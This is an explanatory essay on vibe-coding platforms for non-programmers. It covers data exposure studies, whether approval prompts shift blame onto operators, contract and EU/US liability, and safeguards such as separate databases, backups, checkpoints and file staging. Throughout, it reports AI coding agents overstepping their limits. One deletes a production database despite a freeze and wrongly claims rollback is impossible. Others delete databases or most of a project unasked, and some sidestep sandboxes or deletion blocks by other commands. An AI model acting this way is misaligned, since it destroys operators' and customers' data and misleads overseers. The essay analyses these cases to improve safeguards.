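Not all of the 24,664 are faults. A shop, for example, has to show its products to people who haven't logged in. Email addresses are more worrying. They appeared in about a fifth of the projects that used Supabase, though some may be contact details that the owner wanted to publish. Other exposures were clearly not harmless, including more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and over 200,000 chat messages. These figures can't be compared with Palmer's 10% to find a trend, because the two studies chose their projects differently and counted different things.

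A closer inspection of fewer apps found even more problems. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) randomly picked 200 apps that were live on the web from a set of 9,041 open-source apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. AI auditors searched the code, another agent tested whether each suspected flaw was exploitable, and two of the researchers reviewed what remained. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the apps, and rated about two-thirds of them critical or high in severity. Access control failures were among the main types.

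These apps may not be typical of what non-programmers build, because people who publish their code on GitHub probably know more about software than the groomer does. I expect this makes the apps safer on average, if it makes any difference.

Some access faults are mistakes in code the agent did write. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a Lovable-built education app whose login check was reversed. It blocked people who had logged in and gave full access to those who hadn't, exposing 18,697 user records. A prompt could in principle have shown the faulty lines, but it would have presented them as the login feature the operator had asked for.

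Approval prompts appear when the agent is about to do something, so they don't alert the operator to something the agent has failed to do. Base44, for example, has a prompt for changes that widen access to data, but a table that is open from the start may never trigger it. A platform can address this by asking the operator a question at a point that is sure to come, such as when the app is published.

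Some exposures would be easy to control with an approval prompt, and the operator could answer it well. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Around 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. One exposed conversations with patients at a care home for children. On some of the tools, apps were public unless the user changed a setting.

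The platforms objected that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to check, and that a public app being visible is no more a breach than a public web page. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. The owners of many of the 380,000 apps may well have done the same. But the manager of a care home can decide without help whether anyone on the internet should be able to open an app, and a platform that uses a default setting makes that decision for them.

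### What approving a plan settles

A plan can also reveal missing protections, because it describes the finished app and not just the next command. The groomer can check whether the plan includes the line "customers can see only their own bookings" and ask for it if it doesn't. But the groomer has to think of it first, and Albergotti points out that inexperienced users may not know the right questions to ask.

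Replit says its agent does not change a project's code or data in Plan mode. That restriction ends once the operator approves the plan, and Replit's guide to the mode describes no mechanism that would then stop the agent from taking a step outside the plan.

Suppose the groomer approves a plan to add online payments, and the plan lists changes to the bookings table as out of scope. Halfway through, the payment feature fails because the bookings table has no column for a price. The agent should stop and ask. If it adds the column anyway, the line in the plan was, like Lemkin's freeze, only an instruction that the model was supposed to follow. Adding a column is fairly harmless, but the plan would not have stopped the agent from deleting one either.

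Approving a plan also leaves most technical choices to the agent. The groomer has agreed to online payments, but the agent decides which database tables to create, which outside software to install and what each visitor's browser may request. This is mostly good, since the groomer couldn't make those choices anyway, but it means that an approved plan is poor evidence that the groomer accepted any particular choice.

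Replit's background tasks give the operator more control. Finished changes wait for review by default, and rejecting them keeps them out of the main version, whatever the agent did while working. Operators lose this control if they turn on "Automatically apply changes". Rejecting changes also can't undo anything the agent has done outside the project, such as sending a test message to a real customer.

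The operator's review can catch only the faults that the operator has a way to check for. To test the line about bookings, the groomer could create two customer accounts, log in as one and look for the other's appointments. If they appear, the groomer has found a serious fault without reading any code. If they don't, the groomer knows only that the booking page doesn't display them. The database may still send every customer's phone number to anyone who rewrites the request, as Palmer's script did. To find that out, the groomer needs a tool or a person that can rewrite the request too.

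## Who is responsible for an action the operator approved

Suppose the dog groomer asks for a shorter booking form, and the agent proposes `ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN phone;`. The groomer clicks "Approve", which deletes every customer's phone number. There is no backup, so when a dog later falls ill at the salon, nobody can ring its owner.

Whether the groomer is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the loss about. The groomer's click helped cause the loss, because the column would have survived without it, but the agent's choice of command and the platform's failure to keep a copy also contributed. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Legal responsibility concerns who has to pay, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

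An approval log helps answer the causal question by showing that someone using the groomer's account allowed the command at a certain time. It can't show that the groomer understood the command, which matters a great deal for blame.

### The case against the prompt

The charge that approval prompts shift blame unfairly has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a choice only if they knew what they were choosing and had power over it.
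2. Non-programmer operators often lack that knowledge.
3. The prompt records the choice as theirs.
4. The prompt therefore moves blame onto them without giving them any understanding.

The argument draws on older criticism of human oversight in other fields. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) covers nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

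One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, and the control room's design had misled the operators, but those facts got less attention.

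Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly in the few minutes they had. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a handover that then goes badly counts as the pilot's failure.

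An approval prompt can have the same effect. If the platform's only job is to display the command and wait for approval, the groomer is responsible for whatever happens after the click. The closest thing to a prompt in Elish's article is a 2015 Tesla proposal to have drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. But unlike a driver, who can look in the mirror first, the groomer has no way to check the SQL before approving it.

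Elish wrote about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the US, and left legal liability aside. The operator of an automated system does not always become a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known massive overdoses. The technicians saw an error message and could not know that the machine had already delivered a dose. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

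Both patterns could occur on vibe-coding platforms. If strangers can read the bookings table because the agent never wrote an access rule, the groomer resembles the Therac-25 technicians, who had no sign that anything was wrong. A groomer who approved a deletion a second before the data vanished is much easier to blame.

The other main source for this charge is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that people mostly can't do this oversight, and that requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm does harm, the blame then falls on frontline staff rather than on the vendor or the managers who chose it. In one of Green's examples, Detroit's police chief blamed poor detective work for a wrongful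 arrest that followed a mistaken face-recognition match.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review their case. The equivalent for a vibe-coding platform would be to test whether people who can't program can answer its prompts before it relies on their answers.

The comparison with government staff is imperfect, because a caseworker rarely has a say in which algorithm the agency buys, while the groomer picked the platform and benefits from the app. Still, many US policymakers share the underlying assumption that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that this assumption needs much closer scrutiny.

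### How people reacted to the Replit deletion

The reaction to Jason Lemkin's lost database only partly supports Elish's claim about public blame.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the product was at fault. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He did not suggest in those remarks that Lemkin should have supervised the agent better.

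The technology news site The Stack was harsher, asking whether Lemkin was gullible enough to believe a model's output without reading the manual. Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature that the agent had said would not work. The Stack also asked whether such tools should be anywhere near a production system, so it did not blame only the user.

These reactions concern different parts of the episode. Masad was talking about the deletion, which reading the manual would not have prevented, because the agent ran the command without asking. The manual would have helped only afterwards, when Lemkin believed the data was gone. It is reasonable to hold Replit responsible for the deletion and to think that Lemkin could have handled the aftermath better.

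Lemkin also hadn't approved anything. If Replit's software had shown him `npm run db:push` and he had clicked "Approve", his critics would have had a record of him allowing the deletion, and Masad could easily have shifted some of the blame to him. Lemkin also had a large audience, and a groomer who reported the same loss to customer support might get a less gracious answer.

### When ignorance is no excuse

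The first step of the argument is too strong, because people are often to blame for things they did in ignorance. The philosopher Holly Smith's article "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a baby's eyes by giving too much oxygen. The doctor hadn't read a medical journal's report of the danger, but is still at fault because doctors ought to keep up with medical research. So the step should say that blame requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were choosing.

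Defenders of the platforms can also point out that the groomer knew that AI makes mistakes and that they couldn't check the code, but still stored their customers' phone numbers in the app. On this view, the groomer made their mistake long before the prompt, when they took on a job they couldn't supervise.

The operator is sometimes responsible for an action they approved. Someone with no training who builds a public app for medical records is taking a serious risk with other people's privacy. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to put protected health information, payment card data and other sensitive records into its standard service, so a customer who does so anyway has little excuse.

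The groomer's case is different because Lovable teaches beginners to build tools that store clients' names and phone numbers. The company can't easily argue that the groomer was reckless to try building one.

Knowing that the agent sometimes makes mistakes doesn't enable the groomer to recognize that this command is one, because the groomer still can't tell what `DROP COLUMN` does. It does give the groomer a reason to export the database now and then, which takes no programming. If the groomer is at fault, it is mainly for having no copy of the data. Approving the command adds very little to that fault, since the groomer would be equally at fault for the missing copy if the agent had never asked for approval.

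Programmers also get blamed for careless approvals, and many admit to approving risky actions without close review. A programmer who carelessly approves `DROP COLUMN phone` deserves more blame than the groomer who approves the same command. The groomer could not have understood the command by reading it, but the programmer could have, much as Smith's doctor could have read the journal. The difference in blame is smaller for a command like `python3 setup.py`, which hides what it will run.

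### What only the operator knows

Platforms have a good reason to give operators some of the responsibility. Replit publishes a table that divides security duties between itself and its customers, and explains that some of the customer's duties "depend on context only you have". In the August 2026 version, Replit is responsible for generating the code, for the software around the agent, and for backing up published apps and the databases it manages. The customer is responsible for reviewing the code's correctness and security, approving sensitive actions, and deciding who can see what in the published app.

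Many decisions depend on facts that only the operator knows. The groomer knows that the phone numbers matter on Saturdays, that bookings from 2022 can be deleted, and that a former employee should lose access. An engineer at Replit could not work any of that out from the database. The second step of the argument therefore holds for only some questions, even with the same operator.

Replit's chief executive said the company no longer cared about professional coders, yet Replit tells customers to "read what it wrote", especially the parts that handle logins and data. Knowing a business well doesn't help anyone find a fault in a login check. Replit also wants customers to treat each approval as "a real review, not a click-through", but paying attention won't help a groomer who can't understand the command.

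Many approvals involve two questions that need different kinds of knowledge. The table separates the two questions for some decisions in a booking app.

| Decision | What the operator can judge | What needs technical knowledge or a test |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a column | Whether the business still needs the data | Whether the command deletes it, and what else depends on it |
| Publishing the app | Whether strangers should be able to open it | Whether strangers can also read the database behind it |
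| Adding a discount | Who should get it, and how much | Whether a customer can alter the price before paying |
| Removing old bookings | How long to keep them | Whether the command also removes new ones |

When an approval prompt shows only raw SQL, a pet groomer who answers "yes" may mean "we no longer need a phone field on the form", but the log records consent to erasing every phone number already collected.

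### Giving the duty to whoever can prevent the harm cheaply

Losses can be allocated without first deciding who deserves blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent the next one.

To use invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 operators each approve one column deletion a year, and that 1% of these deletions destroy data worth $2,000 to its owner. The platform could copy each column before deleting it, for 5 cents a copy, or each operator could pay a freelance developer $50 to check the command.

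| | Cost per deletion | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses if nobody does anything | $20 on average | $200,000 |
| Platform copies the column first | $0.05 | $500 |
| Operator pays a developer to check | $50 | $500,000 |

A sensible operator won't pay $50 to avoid an average loss of $20. So making operators bear the losses doesn't get the commands checked, and each year about a hundred operators lose $2,000 each. The platform could prevent nearly all of these losses for $500, but if its customers bear them, its only reason to do so is to protect its reputation.

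The same reasoning leaves operators responsible for many decisions. The groomer can easily decide whether an app should be public, while the platform could only guess. Operators are also best placed to protect their own passwords and explain what their data is for. If the platform paid for every loss, some operators would take less care, and the platform would probably raise its prices or restrict what the agent can do. Responsibility should therefore depend on the type of decision, roughly as in the first table.

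The customers whose phone numbers are in the database can do almost nothing to prevent harm except withhold their numbers. They have the strongest claim to compensation, however the groomer and the platform divide the cost.

### The terms of service

Current contracts assign responsibility differently. Lovable's terms, last updated in June 2026, make customers "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable accepts no liability for lost customer data unless it was grossly negligent or did something wrong on purpose. It also limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer who pays $25 a month could recover at most $300, and one on the free plan could recover nothing. These terms apply only as far as the law permits.

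Replit has separate terms for business and private customers. A copy of its commercial agreement, dated February 2026 and hosted on another website, has the same 12-month limit. The agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and requires them to defend Replit if someone harmed by their use of the platform sues the company (Replit, 2026). If a leak from the booking app led the groomer's customers to sue Replit, the groomer could have to defend Replit as well.

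In the same agreement, Replit does promise that the platform will work largely as its documentation describes. According to that documentation, Replit is responsible for backing up the databases it manages, so a business customer might have a claim if a backup is missing.

Private customers seem to get less. In *Limitation on all categories of damages*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a September 2026 clause that excludes even direct damages, the immediate losses a fault causes, where the law allows. Replit's consumer terms also changed in August. They now admit users as young as 13 with a parent's permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary. Some of the people with sole responsibility for an app may therefore be schoolchildren.

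Companies that sell to professional developers use similar wording. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for whatever follows from a customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output". A software firm can employ someone to do that review, but Lovable gives essentially the same duty to people who came to it because they had no one on staff to do it.

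Lovable's desktop app can change and delete files on the user's own computer. Lovable's *Desktop App Terms* (2026) warn that these actions may happen without a separate confirmation, and exclude liability for files lost through them, "whether approved by you or carried out autonomously".

Under that clause, the user bears the loss whether or not they clicked "Approve". This is a problem for the last step of the argument, at least as a claim about contracts, because the contract assigned the loss to the user before any prompt appeared, and turning the prompts off wouldn't change that.

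It also supports a milder view, that prompts can warn people without transferring any fault to them. Just as a patient's consent leaves the surgeon's duty of care in place, a platform could promise that a user's approval of an action doesn't change the platform's own duties. The groomer would then get whatever protection the prompt offers without giving anything up. The terms described here contain no such promise, and Replit lists the approval of sensitive actions among the customer's duties.

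A record of approval is more likely to affect who is held responsible where these contracts don't settle the question. An employee who built a staff database on one of these platforms might have to explain the approval to a manager. The groomer's customers never agreed to Lovable's terms and could use the log as evidence that the groomer was careless. Operators may also blame themselves for approving the action. As Elish points out, people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

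### European product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will strengthen some of those rights for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a 12-month cap would not apply to such a claim.

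The directive counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage, unless the data is used for professional purposes. The groomer's bookings are business records, so the groomer could not claim for the lost phone numbers. Someone whose coding agent wiped their family photos might be able to claim. Only individuals can claim, and a person who can restore the data free of charge may have no loss to claim for.

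The directive doesn't count leaked data as destroyed data. Leaks are covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which the groomer will usually be the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. Controllers have the main duties towards the people whose data is in the database, whoever wrote the code.

For the claims that remain, the directive supports arguments on both sides about approval prompts. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the needs of the people the product is meant for. A platform aimed at people who can't program may therefore have to be safe for people who can't read SQL. The directive's introductory text also states that a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe.

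However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a company would probably use the approval log to argue this. The court would then have to decide, much as in Smith's example, whether this person should have known better. No court can have applied the new rules yet, because they don't cover products that came onto the market before the starting date. It may also be unclear when an online service that changes every week "came onto the market".

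### The AI Act's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

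These rules come much closer to meeting Green's objection than a requirement for human approval alone, because they address whether the person can do the job. A prompt that shows raw SQL to a groomer would be unlikely to satisfy them.

But Article 14 probably doesn't reach an ordinary vibe-coding platform. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and in a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. General app building is not on the list, though an app that someone builds could still be high-risk. If the groomer made a tool that used AI to rank job applicants and offered it to other salons, the groomer might become the provider of a high-risk system and have to design proper oversight for it.

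The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Anyone building such a system will need to check which dates are now in force. Neither timetable makes much difference to the groomer's booking app.

### The position in the United States

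Product liability in the US is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed where they concerned the app's design. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Similar action might be appropriate against a platform that told beginners they needed no technical knowledge and then relied on their duty to review the code.

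Neither case involved a user who had approved the harmful action, so neither settles how much approval should count against someone who couldn't understand what they were approving. US law remains uncertain on this question, and the platforms' terms make a public ruling less likely. According to ConductAtlas, Replit's consumer terms now send disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days. Lovable lets customers sue in Delaware, but only individually and without a jury, which few people would do over $300.

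## Safeguards that prevent or undo damage without asking

A platform can protect the groomer's phone numbers without asking the groomer about SQL. It can keep the agent away from the real bookings, or keep a copy to restore if the agent deletes them. The first safeguard is containment, which means that an action can't reach anything that matters, such as live data, real customers or the owner's money. The second is reversibility, which means that someone can undo an action without losing anything else of value.

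An action with either property can usually go ahead without an approval prompt, because a mistake would do little harm. The table sorts some actions an agent might take while building a booking app.

| Action | Contained? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete made-up bookings from a development database | Yes | Usually, and it hardly matters |
| Redesign a page that isn't published yet | Yes | Yes |
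| Add an empty column to the live database | No | Yes |
| Delete the phone column from the live database | No | Only if a backup exists |
| Charge a customer's card | No | Only by a refund |
| Email every customer | No | No |
| Send a secret key to a stranger | No | No, though the owner can replace the key |

Asking in advance makes the most sense for emails, payments and secrets, because their effects can't be contained or fully undone. The groomer can answer some of these requests well, since she needs no training to understand "Send this message to 1,240 customers?" Prompts about made-up bookings are the least useful because they take up her attention and protect nothing.

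Where an action belongs in the table depends largely on the platform's design. Deleting the phone column is dangerous if the agent works directly on the live database and harmless if it works on a copy.

### A separate database for the agent

The separation that Replit introduced after the loss of Jason Lemkin's data works as Replit's *Development and production* explains. Suppose the groomer asks for a shorter booking form and the agent decides to delete the phone column:

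1. The agent deletes the column from the development database. The published app uses the production database, which still holds every phone number.
2. The groomer tries the new form in the preview, which runs on development data.
3. The groomer starts to publish the new version. Replit prepares to make the same change to the production database and warns that it could remove data.
4. The groomer can create a temporary copy of the live app and its data, with the change already made, and try that first.
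5. Replit changes the production database only after the groomer approves.

The groomer still has to answer a prompt, but it is a better one than a request to run `DROP COLUMN` during a build. It comes after the groomer decides to publish, it concerns real data, and the groomer can test the result before answering.

Renaming a column can still delete its data. Software that checks only the database's structure can't distinguish changing `phone` to `mobile` from deleting one column and adding another. Replit therefore asks the operator to confirm a rename, and if the operator doesn't, it drops the old column's data. A groomer who never asked for a rename may not realise that the agent made one.

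Replit's separation gives the agent read-only access to production data, which helps it find faults but also lets it see customers' details. The protection applies to the production database that Replit manages, so if the app keeps its bookings with another company, the operator can't assume that the same limits apply.

Lovable has moved in this direction too. Its drafts are copies of a project in which people can try out changes. Lovable's *Explore changes with drafts* describes an earlier version in which every draft used the live app's data, so deleting a booking in a draft deleted a real booking. Now a draft on Lovable's built-in backend usually has its own database, filled with example data.

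Some drafts still share the live database, for instance when the project uses the operator's own Supabase account. A banner appears above the preview only when the data is not real, so a draft that can damage live data has no banner. That seems the wrong way round for beginners, who are unlikely to notice that a banner is missing.

Even a draft with its own database can affect the outside world, because it uses the live app's connected services. An email the app sends through one of them reaches a real inbox. If the groomer has used a live key to connect their own Stripe account for card payments, a test payment takes real money.

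### When containment gets in the way

Containment also blocks some changes people need to make. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a post on Replit's forum, a customer who had worked with databases since 1989 wanted to turn a free-text field in the live database into a fixed list of options. The customer needed to convert the existing entries at the same moment the app's code changed, but couldn't find a way to do it. Replit's production databases were still in beta then. Its publishing process now guides operators through structural changes, and they can turn on manual editing of live data, but the agent still can't convert the existing entries for them.

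Restrictions that interfere with work too often can leave people with less protection than they started with, because people turn them off. Among the 290 reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked ordinary work such as running tests and building programs. The agent's software then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turned the sandbox off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

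### Refusing to delete columns

A platform can let the agent work in the live database but refuse the changes most likely to do damage there. By default, Lovable does not let the agent delete or rename columns or tables, change the type of data a column holds, or add a required column without a default value. The agent has to reach the same result by adding to the database.

The shop owner who wanted a single name field would get a new full-name column with the old names copied into it, and the refusal to delete columns would keep the first-name and last-name columns in place. Customers who had left their last name blank might still end up with no full name, because the copying step could contain the same mistake as before. But their first names would remain in the old column, so the owner could ask the agent to fix the problem whenever someone noticed it, without having to understand why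 the names were recoverable.

The drawback is that old data builds up. After a year of changes, the customer table might contain three versions of each name, and the agent could later read from the wrong one. Keeping old data also creates a privacy risk. A groomer who removes the phone field to hold less personal information still has every old number in the database, where a faulty access rule could expose it. To delete the numbers, the groomer has to relax the permission or write SQL by hand. If the groomer changes the permission to "Ask each time", they have to judge SQL again.

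The refusals also cover only changes to the database's structure. They don't cover deleting rows, although an empty table is as useless to the groomer as a missing one. An operator who deletes rows by hand in Lovable's database view can't undo it. Lovable does show how many rows the operator has selected and ask for confirmation, so someone who meant to delete one booking can see that they have selected 300.

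### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it too, as happened to the developer who lost his Git history to Claude Code. On Lovable, removing a project's database permanently deletes its backups, along with the app's user accounts and stored files. To keep a copy, an operator has to export one beforehand and store it elsewhere.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a business hosted on Railway. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. PocketOS's founder at first thought the data and its backups were gone for good, but Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports.

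Railway then extended delayed deletion to requests made through its API, which programs, including agents, use to send it commands. It now keeps the data for 48 hours after such a request in case the owner wants it back. Earlier that month, a customer had deleted the wrong volume, the storage that holds a database's files, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway says it is also separating backups from volumes, so that deleting one can't also delete the other.

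Delayed deletion suits non-programmers because nobody has to judge the deletion beforehand. The owner has time to notice that the app has stopped working, which takes no training. But delayed deletion covers only some kinds of data loss. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked Railway for help after replacing a volume by mistake. The reply was that the 48-hour period applied if the old volume had been deleted, but not if it had been wiped and reused. If it had been deleted, the customer would have a restoration link by email.

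A children's science education business had a similar problem after someone ran `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, an SQL command that deletes a whole group of tables and everything that depends on them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the business asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS had received. The two losses look identical to an owner who sees an empty app, but Railway answered that they were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself, while the SQL command had deleted only the volume's contents.

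### Going back to an earlier version

A checkpoint is a saved state of a project that the operator can return to. Replit's agent makes checkpoints automatically, for example when it finishes a feature or before it tries to repair a serious fault. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each one contains the project's files and settings, the software packages it uses, the conversation with the agent, and the contents of the development database. To roll back, the operator opens the history, picks a checkpoint and confirms. If that goes too far back, the operator can move forward again.

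The groomer's real customers are in the production database, however, and rolling back to a checkpoint never changes that. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate procedure called point-in-time recovery:

1. The operator opens the database tool and selects the production database.
2. Under the advanced settings, the operator opens "Point-in-time recovery" and chooses to restore the database.
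3. The operator enters a date and time, which by default can be any second in the past seven days.
4. Replit replaces the live data with the data as it stood at that moment.

This changes the data but not the app's code. To return both to how they were on Monday, the groomer has to restore the database, roll the project back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

Lovable also treats code and data separately. It calls its version history a "safety net", but reverting to an earlier version restores only the project's code and the functions that run on its server, so any customer records the agent has damaged since then stay damaged. A beginner could easily expect reverting to restore the data too. On the forum of Bubble, an older service for building apps without code, a user reported in *"Revert to a previous version" does not restore data* that they had set up a step that deleted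 data by mistake, reverted the app, and found that the data did not come back.

Restoring a database can also destroy newer data. Suppose the phone numbers disappear on Monday evening and the groomer doesn't notice until Saturday. Restoring the database to Monday afternoon brings back the numbers but deletes every booking made since. Replit warns that a restore affects the whole database, even if only one table is missing. Bubble's *Database Copy & Backups* calls restoring a dangerous operation, partly because people who have signed up since the chosen date lose their accounts.

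The groomer would need to save the week's new bookings before restoring, which would be easy to forget in a panic. After a restore, Replit's point-in-time recovery can go further back but not forward again, so the groomer couldn't undo the restore.

Better tools can sometimes avoid this choice. Coutermarsh's *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes* describes a feature of PlanetScale, a database service for developers, that reverses a change to a database's structure and keeps the data people have added since. A vibe-coding platform with a similar feature could give the groomer both the phone numbers and the week's bookings.

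The timing of a backup also matters. Netlify's *Backup and recovery* describes an automatic backup whenever a customer publishes, just before something is most likely to go wrong. Lovable takes no backup when an operator accepts a draft, although accepting it can change the live database immediately. The operator can export the database first or rely on a daily backup, which may be almost a day old. Even a recent backup may be incomplete. The backups described in Supabase's *Database Backups* leave out uploaded files, so restoring one would not bring back deleted photos of the groomer's clients.

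### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

Staging combines containment with reversibility. The agent's changes stay separate from the real files or data until someone accepts them, and rejecting them leaves the originals unchanged. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for files on Linux computers.

The agent sees what look like the computer's ordinary files, but when it changes or deletes one, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list shows an unexpected change, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them, which applies them to the original files, or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

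Staging can't protect a password stored in a file, because reading the file can't be undone. YoloFS therefore also has access rules for files and folders. A user can allow all access, allow only reading, forbid access, or have YoloFS ask either before a program writes to a file or before it opens the file at all. The rules apply whichever command the agent uses. This closes a common gap in the 290 reports, where an agent that couldn't delete a file with `rm` could delete it with another command.

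YoloFS lets the agent start building a program without a prompt. If a malicious component tries to read the user's login key during the build, YoloFS stops it and shows a prompt that names the file. A user who has never heard of a login key may be puzzled by this prompt. Denying access to such files from the start would make the prompt unnecessary.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents could use the snapshots to correct themselves. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to tidy the layout of the code also deleted two documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects, and in the other it inspected the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in eight projects, although the researchers had not told it to look for any.

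In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and treated them as normal. One script had copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, another had reset the project's settings during an installation, and a third, described as a fix for two settings files, had overwritten them. The user had yet to decide on any of these changes, so Zhong and colleagues count them as correctable by the user.

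A groomer probably wouldn't correct them, because the review would list files such as `config.json` as modified, and the groomer would have no more idea than the agent whether that was right. The eight self-corrections matter more for people without training, because no human had to judge anything. But they may be harder to achieve in real projects. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out.

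A second test measured how often the system interrupts people. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of approval prompts without making the agent less successful. Codex needed just as few, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command has to leave the sandbox. These figures don't include the final review that YoloFS adds, which could take a non-programmer longer than answering all the prompts it replaces.

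No people took part in either test. In the routine tasks, a script allowed every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results therefore show a good deal about what the agents can do with better information, but they aren't direct evidence of what a groomer would do at the final review. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a change to an online database, though Zhong and colleagues think the same ideas could work there.

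In a company, someone other than the operator can accept the changes. Netlify's *Access control* gives the example of an employee who uses an agent to update the products for a spring sale. The agent's changes stay on a separate branch of the database until a developer or the team's owner publishes them. The groomer works alone, so no one else can accept the changes.

### Noticing the damage and finding the way back

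Undo protects the groomer only if they notice the damage while a good copy still exists. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, where the information was available, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% had not noticed at all, typically because someone had quietly taken their passwords or keys. People who never notice a loss don't report it, so the true share of immediate discoveries is probably lower.

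How quickly an operator notices a loss depends on what is missing. If the whole booking calendar is empty, the groomer will know by the next morning. But the groomer might not notice for weeks that the phone numbers are gone, since they're needed only in an emergency, and by then Replit's default seven-day recovery window will have passed. Paying customers on some plans can extend the window to 28 days, but extending it after the loss doesn't restore history Replit has already discarded.

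The operator also has to know that recovery is possible. In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a Replit agent told a customer that every table in an app was empty. The customer had another copy and warned others on the forum to keep backups because Replit could erase everything in an instant. Another user replied that Replit already kept backups. A customer who had no copy and didn't know about Replit's backups might have started over from nothing.

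Choosing the right version is also difficult. AI writes the descriptions of Replit's checkpoints, and one of Replit's own examples is "Transitioned from Plan to Build mode", from which a groomer could learn nothing about the state of the bookings. Replit suggests asking the agent whether to roll back or repair the fault. That may work well, but an agent that misunderstood what it broke could recommend the wrong checkpoint.

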